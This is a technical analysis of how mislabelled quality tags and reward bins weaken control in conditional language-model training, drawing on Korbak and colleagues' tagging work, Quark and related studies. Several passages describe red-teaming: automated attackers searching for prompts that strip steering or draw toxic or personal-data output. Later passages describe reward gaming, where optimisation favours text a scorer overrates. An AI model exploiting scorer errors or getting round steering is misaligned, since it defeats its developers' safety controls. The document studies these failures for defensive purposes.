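In models with about 400 million parameters, splicing strengthened steering by 12.2% at the highest setting and did not affect fluency. Models with and without splicing resisted hostile prompts about equally well, but Castillo and colleagues think this was mainly because such small models follow instructions poorly. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether splicing improves robustness.

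The main test used a model with about 3 billion parameters and steered its replies towards 50 concepts, one at a time, with ten ordinary instructions for each. An automated attacker then added text to the instructions to remove the concept while keeping the reply fluent, and had up to eight attempts to improve that text. A language model graded how strongly each reply expressed the concept.

The separate-channel model kept 92% of its concept score when its steering signal came from examples of the concept, and 88% when it came from a one-sentence description. Two other models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, received the concept as an instruction in the prompt and kept 26% and 19%. They started with scores similar to the separate-channel model's, but each lost at least half of its score after the attacker's first attempt.

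These figures exaggerate the benefit of the channel itself. Castillo and colleagues also trained an existing model, Pythia, on the same steered conversations from the later training of their own model, but put the concept in Pythia's prompt. Pythia kept 85% when the concept appeared as an instruction and 73% when it was a list of attributes. Much of the robustness to this attack therefore seems to come from training on steered conversations.

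The channel made a larger difference against a stronger attacker, which could use the model's internal calculations to optimise its added input directly.

| Method | Concept score kept, automated prompt search | Concept score kept, direct optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channel, concept from examples | 92% | 81% |
| Separate channel, concept from a description | 88% | 81% |
| Pythia, trained to follow an instruction in the prompt | 85% | 33% |
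| Pythia, trained to follow a list of attributes | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prompted | 26% | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompted | 19% | 34% |

Castillo and colleagues did not vary tag noise, so their experiments cannot show how much wrong tags lower the ceiling on control. A program computed their training signals from the text, so any errors were consistent rather than random. The results do suggest that factors other than tag accuracy can make two models differ greatly in how well they resist a prompt.

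### Red-teaming a model with quality tags

Korbak and colleagues' simpler scheme, which puts good and bad tags in the text itself, has also been tested by red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. In each round, a second language model received four earlier prompts, sampled to favour the more effective ones, and generated 20 new ones. The researchers put a good tag before each prompt, sampled 512 responses and averaged their scores. They ran ten rounds and repeated the procedure ten times.

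The average score of the responses rose over the rounds, with no clear plateau after the tenth. The tagged model still did far better than a model with ordinary pretraining, by up to a factor of ten on both toxicity and personal data. On toxicity, the tagged model's worst prompt drew an average score of 0.16, compared with 0.96 for the ordinary model's. On personal data, however, the tagged model's worst prompt drew 0.058 detected items per character, more than the ordinary model's 0.036.

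Random tag noise is a poor explanation for these results, even though rising scores fit an evidence ceiling, where the attacker keeps finding prompts with higher odds of bad text. Korbak and colleagues used the same scorer to tag the training text and to grade the responses. In the toxicity experiment, a sentence got the good tag only if it scored at most 0.00056, so the flip rate was zero by the scorer's standard. Responses that average 0.16 therefore cannot be imitations of high-scoring sentences mistakenly tagged as good, though scores for whole responses may differ somewhat from scores for single sentences. The scorer's blind spots could make the responses worse than they appear, but would not raise the measured score.

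The tag's position offers a better explanation. In training, about 99% of sentences came right after their own tag. During the attacks, the researchers put one good tag before the prompt and did not automatically add more before later sentences. The untagged 1% of training sentences were a random sample of good and bad text, so the model's best guide to the quality of an untagged sentence was the text around it, and a hostile prompt could have nearly its full effect. However, Korbak and colleagues mention blocking only the bad tag during the attacks, so the model may sometimes have written a new good tag.

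The tag's position doesn't explain everything either. For toxicity and personal data, the researchers asked the attacker for unfinished sentences, and when a prompt was a single unfinished sentence, the good tag did apply to the words that completed it. The more likely problem here is that the training data contained few examples of how sentences with such hostile openings continue after a good tag, because a consistent scorer would have put a bad tag before most of these sentences.

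The amount of tagged training mattered too. Korbak and colleagues ran the same attacks on models that had ordinary pretraining first and were trained with tags only in the last part. On personal data, it took ten rounds of attack to bring a model trained with tags throughout to the score that a late-tagged model had after one. Both kinds of model used the same scorer and threshold, so tag accuracy cannot explain the difference. This fits the idea that a model can give even an accurate tag too little weight if it has had too little training with that tag.

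Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. One would put a good tag before every generated sentence to show how much the tag's position matters. The other would repeat the attacks on models trained with different shares of randomly flipped tags to measure the ceiling directly.

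## Checking the argument against threshold choices in pretraining with human feedback

Korbak and colleagues trained whole models on tagged text and varied the threshold that separates good from bad. Comparing their results across thresholds may not show how much wrong tags matter. Moving the threshold and mistagging at random both change many tags at once, but they have different effects on the good and bad tags, and it is easy to miss the difference when testing only under the good tag.

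### The models and the main result

Each model had 124 million parameters and the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It was trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the amount that makes the best use of computing power at that size. On all three tasks, a lower score is better.

| Task | Training text | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic text | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of varied text | Probability of toxicity, from Detoxify | 0.00056 |
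| Avoiding personal data | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Detected items per character | 0 |
| Following Python's style guide | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | Style violations per character | 0 |

Every sentence or line of code had its own tag, except for a random 1%. Earlier work had often put one tag before a whole document, and the team found that finer tags worked substantially better. One likely reason is that a single tag on a long document mislabels part of it, but finer tags also give the model far more examples of each tag.

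On toxicity, the model with ordinary pretraining had an average score of 0.0141, and the tagged model's was 92% lower, at 0.0011. The tags and the output scores came from the same scorer. The tagged model's score was still falling when training ended. On personal data, the tagged model scored 0.0013. Models that started with ordinary pretraining scored 0.0018 when tags were used only in the last half of training and 0.0023 when they were used only in the last tenth.

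The team compared tagging with four other ways of using the same scores. Filtering discards low-quality documents before training. The other three either penalise the model for predicting bad text or give better text more weight. Tagging was the only method that no other method beat on both of the team's main measures in any task, although filtering produced cleaner Python.

Tagging did little harm to the models' general ability. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests given after further training, the tagged toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the ordinary model 72.1. For personal data, the tagged model averaged 72.5 and the ordinary model 72.1. The tagged models' text was somewhat less varied, and the tagged Python model solved fewer programming problems than the ordinary one.

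These results show that the method works when the tags follow the scorer exactly. They don't show what happens when some tags are wrong.

### Very strict thresholds

The team's toxicity threshold of 0.00056 is nearly 900 times lower than the common choice of 0.5. In the earlier blog example, the harmless sentence "We walked home instead" scored 0.01 and got the good tag. Under the team's threshold, it would get the bad tag.

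The thresholds of zero are the strictest possible, because a count of errors cannot be negative. A line of Python gets the bad tag for a single missing space after a comma. The detector for personal data looks for the names of people, places and organisations as well as email addresses and card numbers, so "Berlin is cold in January" would get the bad tag if the detector recognised the city. Detoxify gives a probability, which is almost never exactly zero, so the toxicity threshold had to be slightly higher.

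The paper gives no percentile for 0.00056, but one of its authors has said that the team used the good tag for only about the safest 5% of sentences. The settings of related models fit this figure. The page for *kejian/cpsc-debug10* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, describes a model that used ten tags on the same collection of scored text. Its first nine cut points range from 0.00058 to 0.0103, and the fifth is 0.00078. They look like deciles, which divide the sentences into ten equal groups, though the page doesn't call them that. If they are deciles, 0.00056 lies within the lowest tenth, half of all sentences score below about 0.00078, and 80% score below 0.002.

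At such low values, small differences in score probably have almost nothing to do with rudeness. A recipe may score 0.00057 rather than 0.00055 because of its vocabulary or punctuation. A human would therefore find many of the tags on harmless text close to arbitrary, but almost all text tagged good is harmless.

The bad tag covers the other 95%, which is also mostly harmless. We can estimate the average score under it by assuming that the ordinary model's average of 0.0141 is also the average for the training text. If the good tag covers 5% of the text and has an average of 0.0011, the average under the bad tag is

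(0.0141 − 0.05 × 0.0011) / 0.95 ≈ 0.0148

This is only about 5% higher than the ordinary model's average, which leaves a control gap of about 0.014 (own calculation). A bad tag that covered only clearly toxic text would have an average above 0.5. The estimate is rough because the team's sampling settings favoured likely words, which can change how often toxic text appears. The same author has said, without giving figures, that the models tended to generate toxic text under the bad tag, but that the tag was "not bad all the time" because the thresholds were so cautious. The code repository of Korbak and colleagues links to the trained models, so anyone can measure the average.

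The gap factor can be roughly estimated from the same numbers. With an average score of 0.0141, at most 2.8% of the text can score above 0.5, since a larger share would by itself push the average higher than 0.0141. If "truly bad" means a score above 0.5, then α is zero, β is at least 97%, and the gap factor is at most 3% (own calculation). By this standard, the strict threshold eliminates nearly all of the control gap that a threshold of 0.5 could have provided.

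The good tag still reduced toxicity by 92%. This supports the earlier prediction that false alarms do little harm to the good tag when misses are rare. The false alarms excluded the very lowest-scoring text, so they were not random, but this matters little when nearly all harmless text scores close to zero. The model therefore resembles the invented model B, which suited a chatbot operator but had a nearly useless bad tag.

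### Imperfect control without wrong tags

The good tag did not work perfectly. Every training sentence with that tag scored at most 0.00056, but the model's output under it averaged 0.0011. A mixture of good-tagged and bad-tagged text would reach that average if about 4% of it were bad-tagged (own calculation). Mistagging cannot explain the higher average, because the flip rate was zero by the scorer's standard, as in the red-teaming tests.

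Again, one likely cause is that later sentences had no tag of their own. Samples could run to 128 tokens, and for toxicity and personal data, Korbak and colleagues prevented the model from generating either tag. For Python, the model could write a new good tag before each line, and they removed these tags afterwards.

Detoxify also rated each sample as a whole and not sentence by sentence, which may have raised the average slightly.

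An experiment on wrong tags therefore needs a comparison model with no flipped tags. Without one, a researcher could mistake this 4% for an effect of flipping tags.

### What the threshold experiment measured

To choose a threshold, the team trained models with different thresholds, tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each, and compared the results on two measures.

One measure was the average score of text generated under the good tag. The other was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, which served as a rough guide to general ability. The team drew N = 4,096 passages of up to 64 tokens from GPT-3 and calculated

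KL ≈ (1/N) Σ log [ p_GPT-3(x) / p_model(x | good) ]

The result is zero if the model gives every passage the same probability as GPT-3 does, and it rises as the model gives GPT-3's text lower probability. For Python, the team used Codex, an OpenAI model for code, instead of GPT-3.

The resulting figure plots the two measures against each other, with brighter colours for higher thresholds. The team defined the threshold in terms of a reward, which is the negative of the score, so a higher threshold is stricter and fewer sentences get the good tag. A second panel shows the same comparison for filtering, where a stricter threshold removes more documents.

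Neither the paper nor the doctoral thesis that reprints the figure, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), lists the results for each threshold. The labelled marks on the score axis run from 0.003 to 0.006 for tagging and from 0.005 to 0.010 for filtering. If the points fill most of the axis, the choice of threshold changed the tagged models' scores by a factor of about two. All the marks for tagging are well above the final toxicity model's score of 0.0011, and the caption doesn't name the task, so it would be unwise to read the final model's position from this figure.

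The team's final choices are more informative. They picked the settings that did best on the two measures together, and these had very strict thresholds in all three tasks. One would expect this, because both measures concern the good tag. A strict threshold keeps mildly unpleasant text from getting the good tag, and neither measure falls when the bad tag becomes less useful.

The experiment is therefore evidence that the dividing line between the tags affects the behaviour the model learns, and that a very strict line can work well for a user who always sets the good tag.

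### Why a moved threshold differs from random flips

Suppose a corpus is 90% harmless, 8% borderline and 2% toxic, with average toxicity scores of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.8. A loose threshold tags the borderline text as good, and a strict one tags it as bad. With either threshold, some tags may also be flipped at random. The table shows the average score of the text under each tag (own calculation), which a model that fits its training data would reproduce.

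| How the text is tagged | Good tag | Bad tag | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.795 |
| Strict threshold | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.199 |
| Loose threshold, 8% of tags flipped at random | 0.0064 | 0.156 | 0.150 |
| Strict threshold, 16% of tags flipped at random | 0.0051 | 0.074 | 0.069 |

Switching from the loose threshold to the strict one changes 8% of the tags by marking all the borderline text as bad. This removes three-quarters of the control gap. Flipping 8% of the loose threshold's tags at random removes slightly more, about 81%, so the two changes look similar if we measure only the control gap.

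The strict threshold lowers the average toxicity of text under the good tag from 0.005 to 0.001, because it removes the borderline text, which was the most toxic text there. Random flips raise the average to 0.0064, because they give some of the toxic text the good tag.

The same reasoning applies to any corpus. Text just on the good side of a threshold is the worst of the good-tagged text but milder than anything under the bad tag. Moving it to the bad tag lowers the average badness under both tags, and moving the mildest bad-tagged text to the good tag raises both averages. Random flips raise the average under the good tag and lower it under the bad tag.

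A researcher can distinguish a moved threshold from random flips by measuring how the average score of the output changes under each tag. If both averages rise or fall together, the threshold probably moved, whereas random flips are more likely if the averages move towards each other. This test assumes that the same scorer sets the threshold and grades the output, because a different grader might rank borderline text differently.

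Measurements under the good tag alone can be misleading. Suppose a developer starts with the strict threshold and later finds that the average under the good tag has risen from 0.001 to about 0.005. Either loosening the threshold or flipping 16% of the tags would produce this rise. The bad tag's average would distinguish the two, because it would be 0.8 with the looser threshold and 0.074 with the flipped tags.

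The KL divergence from GPT-3 would probably not distinguish random tag flips from a looser threshold. Both changes give the good tag to a wider variety of text. This makes the good-tagged text more like the corpus as a whole, which should bring the model closer to GPT-3. The two kinds of model could therefore look alike on the team's figure.

Korbak and colleagues' threshold experiment cannot replace an experiment with random label flips, because every tag in it followed the scorer and the reported measurements cover only the good tag. The settings of the released toxicity model (*hungry_saha* on Hugging Face) also include the good tag in every automatic test. The author who described the thresholds has also said that the team had not systematically compared the model's capabilities under the two tags. Testing the formulas for uniform mistagging requires experiments that flip labels at random.

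### How a strict threshold could make random flips worse

The threshold that works best with accurate tags may be a poor choice when some tags flip at random. Flips do the most damage to whichever tag covers less text, which was the bad tag in the earlier example where 1% of the text was bad, but the good tag in Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiment, where it covered about 5% of sentences.

Suppose a bug in the data pipeline flips 5% of the tags at random. Since 95% of sentences should have the bad tag, the bug gives the good tag to 4.75% of the corpus by mistake. The other 5% of sentences should have the good tag, and 95% of those keep it, which is also 4.75% of the corpus. Half of the good-tagged text is therefore mislabelled. Most of this mislabelled text is harmless, since most web text is, but on average it is no safer than the rest of the text that should have the bad tag.

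The next table shows the estimated average toxicity score under the good tag for the strict threshold and for a looser one that gives the good tag to the less toxic half of the sentences. The scores are calculated assuming that both models would average 0.0011 with accurate tags and that the training text averages 0.0141, the same as the ordinary model (own calculation).

| Flip rate | Good tag on the safest 5% | Good tag on the safest 50% |
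|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.0014 |
| 5% | 0.0079 | 0.0024 |
| 10% | 0.0104 | 0.0037 |

With the strict threshold, a flip rate of 1% triples the average toxicity under the good tag, and a rate of 10% removes most of the benefit of tagging. The looser threshold is much less sensitive to flips. In practice, its average would probably start somewhat higher because it lets more text through, but a fairly small flip rate could make the strict threshold worse.

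The team also tried a looser threshold. The Hugging Face page for *kejian/cpsc-bincond* lists a threshold of 0.00078, close to the middle cut point of the ten-tag model, but gives no results. Training models at both the stricter and the looser threshold, with and without random flips, would test the prediction.

An imperfect scorer is a different problem from a pipeline bug. If Detoxify gives a veiled insult a score of 0.3, the text is tagged good at a threshold of 0.5 but bad at a threshold of 0.00056. A strict threshold thus keeps many of the scorer's misses out of the good-tagged text, but makes the good tag more vulnerable to errors unrelated to the score. The safer threshold depends on which kind of error is more common. Scorer errors probably matter more in a well-tested pipeline, because no scorer is perfect and a careful developer can find and fix a bug that swaps tags.

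### Missing tags

Leaving a random 1% of sentences untagged brought Korbak and colleagues' model slightly closer to GPT-3, whose text contains no tags, and barely changed how well the model avoided bad text. It may also have helped the model write the later sentences of each sample, which are untagged.

A wrong tag can do more harm than a missing one. The model loses the correct tag in both cases, but a wrong tag also puts the sentence among text of the other kind.

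Suppose each tag goes missing with probability m, whatever the sentence says. The amount of bad text under the good tag and the total amount of text under that tag are both multiplied by 1 − m, so the contamination rate α, which is their ratio, stays the same. The same reasoning applies to β, so missing tags leave the gap factor unchanged. By contrast, flipping 1% of the tags at a base rate of 1% halves the gap factor.

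Missing tags also do less than flipped tags to weaken the model's incentive to use the tags. If 1% of tags are missing at random, the rest still provide 99% of the information that a full set would. If 1% are flipped instead, the tags keep only about 74% of their information about the text, assuming that 1% of sentences are bad and that bad sentences can always be identified from the text (own calculation).

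A larger share of missing tags should therefore be tolerable too. Training left out 5% of the tags for the ten-tag model and 2% for the model with the looser threshold, but neither model's page reports the effect. If too many tags were missing, the model would have fewer examples showing what each tag means.

Missing tags can skew the model's output when they go missing for reasons related to the text. If a scorer often crashes on long, abusive rants, the bad-tagged text will contain too few of them, and the bad tag will produce milder output than it should. The good-tagged text would still be free of rants, because a sentence that loses its tag never gets the opposite one.

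A developer who has lost some tags should therefore leave those sentences untagged rather than guess. Suppose 1% of the text is bad and a storage fault erases 1% of the tags at random. If the developer replaced each lost tag by tossing a coin, half the replacements would be wrong. This would flip 0.5% of all tags and remove a third of the control gap. Leaving the sentences untagged would remove none of it (own calculation).

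## When there are several reward bins instead of two tags

With two tags, every tagging error puts text under the opposite tag, but with five ranked tags, errors vary in size. Putting a slightly rude sentence at the far end of the scale weakens control much more than putting it one bin away from where it belongs. Quark is a useful case because it sorts text into reward bins and reports tests of how the bins affect the result.

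### How Quark works

Korbak and colleagues tagged existing text and pretrained models on it. Quark instead fine-tunes a finished model on text that the model itself generates. For toxicity, Lu and colleagues started from GPT-2 large and proceeded as follows:

1. Sample. The model continues each of 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations.
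2. Score. Perspective rates every continuation, and the prompt, continuation and score go into a pool.
3. Sort. The program ranks the whole pool by score and cuts it into K bins of equal size. Lu and colleagues used K = 5 for toxicity.
4. Train. The program puts the tag for the bin before the prompt, and the model learns to predict the continuation. It trains on all the bins equally often.
5. Sample again. The model continues the prompts under the top tag, which stands for the least toxic bin. The new text joins the pool, and the program sorts everything again.

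The training objective for a prompt x and continuation y is to maximise

log p(y | x, tag) − β Σ_t KL(original model ‖ current model)

The second term penalizes the current model at each token t for how far its next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. It uses the same kind of divergence that Korbak and colleagues measured from GPT-3. With β = 0.05, the penalty is fairly weak. The toxicity run sampled new text 16 times over 8,000 training steps.

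On test prompts, the most toxic of 25 continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.196 under the top tag, compared with 0.527 for the original GPT-2. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose only from 11.3 to 12.5.

The bins are equal in size, so each tag always covers a fifth of the pool. False alarms alone therefore cannot fill one tag with harmless text the way they did in the earlier two-tag example, where 1% of the text was bad. But the tags only rank text relative to the rest of the pool, so if 1% of the pool is toxic, the worst bin will be 95% harmless even with a perfect scorer.

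The meaning of each tag also changes during training. As cleaner samples arrive, a passage that once belonged in the top bin can drop to a lower one. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to teach robots to move faster or more smoothly. It restarts training in every round because the model would otherwise have to unlearn the old meanings. Quark keeps training the same model, so some of what the model has learned about a tag may be out of date even when every current tag is correct.

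### A table in place of two contamination rates

Two tags need only the contamination rates α and β. With K bins, we need a table of the probabilities C(i, j) that text from true bin i receives tag j. A text's true bin is the one that a perfect scorer would have chosen. If p_i is the share of text in true bin i, Bayes' rule gives the make-up of each tag:

share of tag j's text from true bin i = p_i C(i, j) / Σ_k p_k C(k, j)

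The average toxicity under a tag is then the average over the true bins, weighted by these shares.

In this invented example, five equal bins have average toxicities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and 20% of all tags are wrong. In the following table, errors only move text to a neighbouring bin, and each bin swaps 12.5% of its text with each neighbour.

| True bin | Tagged best | Tagged second | Tagged third | Tagged fourth | Tagged worst |
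|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

If errors are instead equally likely to land in any other bin, each diagonal entry is 80% and every other entry is 5%. The two patterns have the same overall error rate but very different effects (own calculation).

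| Tag | Average toxicity, no errors | Errors to any bin | Errors to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 0.103 | 0.056 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.140 | 0.106 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.215 | 0.206 |
| Fourth | 0.35 | 0.328 | 0.363 |
| Worst | 0.60 | 0.515 | 0.569 |
| Worst minus best | 0.55 | 0.413 | 0.513 |

Errors to any bin have the same effect as replacing 25% of the tags with random draws from all five, since a fifth of the draws happen to be right. Each tag then stands for 75% of its own bin and 25% of the whole pool. The pool's share cancels when we subtract one tag from another, so every pair of tags keeps exactly 75% of its separation. For K equal bins and an overall error rate ε, the factor is

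1 − εK / (K − 1)

With K = 2, this equals 1 − 2ε, the two-tag gap factor for a balanced corpus. The average toxicity under the best tag rises from 0.05 to 0.103 because a twentieth of its text comes from the worst bin.

Errors that only move text to a neighbouring bin hardly affect the best and worst tags. Those two tags still have no text in common, and they keep 93% of the difference between their averages. Neighbouring tags do overlap, and if the clean bins have no text in common, they keep 75% of their total variation distance, the same as when errors can move text to any bin.

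The averages don't always show this overlap. The gap between the second and third tags is still exactly 0.10, because both now include some text that is more toxic and some that is less toxic. To tell whether neighbouring tags are distinct, a developer therefore needs to compare the spread of scores under each tag as well as the averages.

### Which pattern is more realistic?

Scorers that rate text on a scale seem to make mostly small errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how strongly people preferred one answer over another, on an ordered scale. On held-out data, the model chose the exact level about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time, so about two-thirds of its errors were off by only one level.

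They also tested both kinds of error directly, using seven-level labels. In one experiment they moved labels up or down by one level, and in the other they replaced them with random levels. They trained a scorer on each set of labels and measured how often it preferred the better of two answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Labels altered | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
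|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level did no measurable harm. The results for moved labels don't fall steadily, so differences of a few points probably mean little, but random replacement lowered results by far more than that. This is indirect evidence about tags, because noisy labels harm a scorer less than they harm a text generator, and small errors in both directions can cancel out.

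Veiled insults are an exception, because a scorer can rate them as harmless and put them in the best bin. A realistic table therefore probably has high values near the diagonal and a few small but important values far from it.

A change in the scorer can also move a lot of text between bins at once. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used a newer version of Perspective to rescore about 100,000 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, whose creators had chosen 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range.

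| Toxicity score | Original count | Count after rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

At least 19,000 sentences left the most toxic range even though their wording had not changed. With fixed score ranges, all of them would have needed new tags. Quark's bins depend only on rank, so a general fall in scores would not change the bins if the order stayed the same. However, Quark stores each score when it generates the text. If the service changed partway through a run, new samples could rank above equally toxic old ones because the newer version gave lower toxicity scores.

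### When quality is a continuous score

Real text doesn't come in five clean classes. A second model treats quality as continuous and derives the bin errors from the scorer's accuracy. Suppose that each text has a true score and a measured score, with higher scores for better text, and that the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Put both on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Then

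average true score, given a measured score of m = ρ × m

The same factor applies to the average of any bin. If the text in a bin measures 1.4 standard deviations above average and ρ is 0.8, its true average is 1.12.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives an equivalent formula for a measured score that is the true score plus independent noise. Its factor is the variance of the true score divided by the variance of the measured score, which equals ρ². The factor becomes ρ when each score is expressed in units of its own standard deviation.

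A developer can estimate ρ from how often the scorer ranks two random texts correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same normal model to relate this accuracy to the true quality that training achieves. In this model, accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so a scorer that ranks 80% of pairs correctly has a ρ of about 0.81 (own calculation).

The next table shows what happens with more bins when ρ is 0.8. All averages are in standard deviations (own calculation).

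| Number of bins | Top bin's measured average | Top bin's true average | Top-tagged text that truly belongs in the top bin | True gap between the middle bin and the next one up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 72% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 65% | 0.43 |
| 9 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 57% | 0.23 |

As the bins get finer, more of the text tagged as top-bin belongs in other bins, but the true quality of the top-tagged text still rises. This is because most of the misplaced text comes from just below the top bin, and a finer top bin covers a higher part of the scale. Someone who looked only at the bin error rate would wrongly conclude that nine bins give worse control than three.

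Neighbouring tags become much harder to tell apart when there are more bins. With nine bins, the middle tag and the next one up differ by only 0.23 standard deviations in average true quality, while texts with the same measured score vary by 0.6. A chatbot operator who always sets the top tag should still gain from finer bins, but someone who wants nine noticeably different settings is unlikely to get them.

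The normal model has a weakness when applied to toxicity, because most text is about equally harmless. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that popular scorers give very different scores to equally good answers. When the prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one scorer gave six correct names scores ranging from −1.3 to −19.3. A wrong name got −18.8, higher than one of the correct names.

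Equal-sized bins can give different tags to equally good text. If 60% of a pool is equally harmless, five bins must split that text across at least three tags. The differences between those tags then reflect the scorer's quirks, as they probably did with Korbak and colleagues' very low threshold. In this case, extra bins would not improve the top tag's true quality.

### What Quark's ablations can tell us

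Lu and colleagues ran several ablations on the toxicity task. An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes.

Increasing the number of bins from three to nine lowered toxicity and made the text slightly less fluent. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower toxicity to the higher average reward in a smaller top bin. The normal model also predicts this higher average, but it does so for every positive ρ, including ρ = 1 (a perfect scorer), so we can't tell from this result how many tags were wrong.

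The loss of fluency may not come from wrong tags either. In the robot experiments, a simple rule computed each score exactly from the recorded movement, so no movement was put in the wrong bin. Kang and colleagues still found a drawback when they used more bins to make a simulated robot arm work faster.

| Number of bins | Steps needed when successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 139 | 70.3% |
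| 8 | 120 | 63.2% |
| 16 | 116 | 57.7% |
| 32 | 112 | 28.1% |

The top bin holds a quarter of the examples when there are four bins but only about 3% when there are 32, so the model has far fewer examples with the top tag to learn from. The same shortage could explain Quark's loss of fluency.

Quark's tags also stayed in order at every point in training that Lu and colleagues measured, with toxicity falling steadily from the worst bin's tag to the best bin's. Toxicity also fell under every tag as training went on. The ordering rules out complete confusion between the tags, but it is weak evidence about smaller error rates, because both patterns in the five-bin example keep the tags in order even when 20% of them are wrong.

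Other ablations changed how the model sampled new text or which bins it trained on. The toxicity figure is the highest score among 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.

| Version | Maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Variety of three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Quark | 0.194 | 12.7 | 0.83 |
| New samples under random tags | 0.286 | 12.4 | 0.84 |
| New samples from the original model | 0.291 | 12.5 | 0.80 |
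| Training on the best bin only | 0.115 | 21.9 | 0.66 |
| No tags, training on the best bin only | 0.263 | 14.2 | 0.77 |

In Quark, sampling under random tags instead of the top tag raised maximum toxicity from 0.194 to 0.286, nearly as high as when sampling from the original model. The top tag must therefore have steered the model toward less toxic text than a random tag would. Mistagging should weaken this advantage, because the more the tags overlap, the more sampling under the top tag resembles sampling under a random one. Wrong tags could therefore both blur what each tag means and make the next round's training text worse.

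Training on only the best bin lowered maximum toxicity to 0.115, but perplexity rose by nearly three-quarters and the text became much more repetitive. Lu and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to the small set of top samples. The lower bins apparently help the model keep writing varied, fluent text, even though the user never sets their tags. The robot experiments also suggest that keeping lower-quality data helps. On a conveyor-belt task, the grasping rate of a robot that learned from only the fastest fifth of its successful attempts fell from 8.3 cans per minute to 6.3 over the rounds, while the robot with quality tags reached 13.0.

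Quark's ablations are consistent with the argument about mistagging, but they don't test it, because none of them measures bin confusion or adds noise to the tags. Lu and colleagues also published no error bars. Perspective both assigned the tags and graded the output, so no tag was wrong by the standard used for grading.

Human judgements offer a partial check. In comparisons on the same kind of prompt, people rated Quark's text as less toxic than GPT-2's 21% of the time, more toxic 7% of the time, and no different the rest of the time, so the top tag did reduce toxicity as people see it. To measure the effect of bin errors, a researcher would have to move a known share of the tags, to neighbouring bins in one run and to any bin in another, and then grade the output with a different scorer.

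### Why repeated sampling can favour overrated text

Text reaches the top bin either because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. In a single round of tagging, the overrated text lowers the top bin's true average by a predictable amount. Quark then trains on that bin, samples under its tag and selects again. If the model copied the top fifth exactly in each round, three rounds would leave only text from the top 1/125 of the original distribution (own calculation). Overrated text that was too rare to matter at first can make up most of what remains.

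The errors must also be learnable. Random tag flips have no pattern for the model to learn, but a scorer's consistent mistakes do.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a misleading feature gives them scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output gets the highest score. Suppose the model initially produces the three outputs 59%, 40% and 1% of the time, and in each round it learns to copy the highest-scoring fifth of its own samples (own calculation).

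| Round | Good output | Middling output | Overrated output | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 59% | 40% | 1% | 0.564 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0.621 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.625 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The score looks trustworthy at the start because better outputs mostly get higher scores. The first round improves true quality by removing the middling output. The overrated output then grows fivefold each round until nothing else is left, and the average score rises throughout. Quark should change much more slowly, since it keeps old samples, trains on every bin and penalises departures from the original model.

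The same rise and fall has appeared in experiments with other training methods. Gao and colleagues used a large scorer as the standard of true quality and trained smaller scorers to imitate it. They then optimised text against the small scorers, through reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. The large scorer's rating rose and then fell, while the small scorers' ratings kept rising. Under the normal model, true quality would have kept rising with the measured score, only more slowly, so some errors must have been of a different kind, as with the overrated output above.

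Very few errors can severely weaken control. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) describes a test based on Sudoku puzzles, where a program can check every answer. Researchers added bad answers with high rewards to the scorer's training data. When these made up only 0.05% of the data, more than 80% of the trained generator's answers were invalid. By contrast, flipping 0.05% of the tags uniformly at random in a balanced two-tag corpus would remove only 0.1% of the control gap (own calculation). The Sudoku test used reinforcement learning, so this figure may not apply to Quark.

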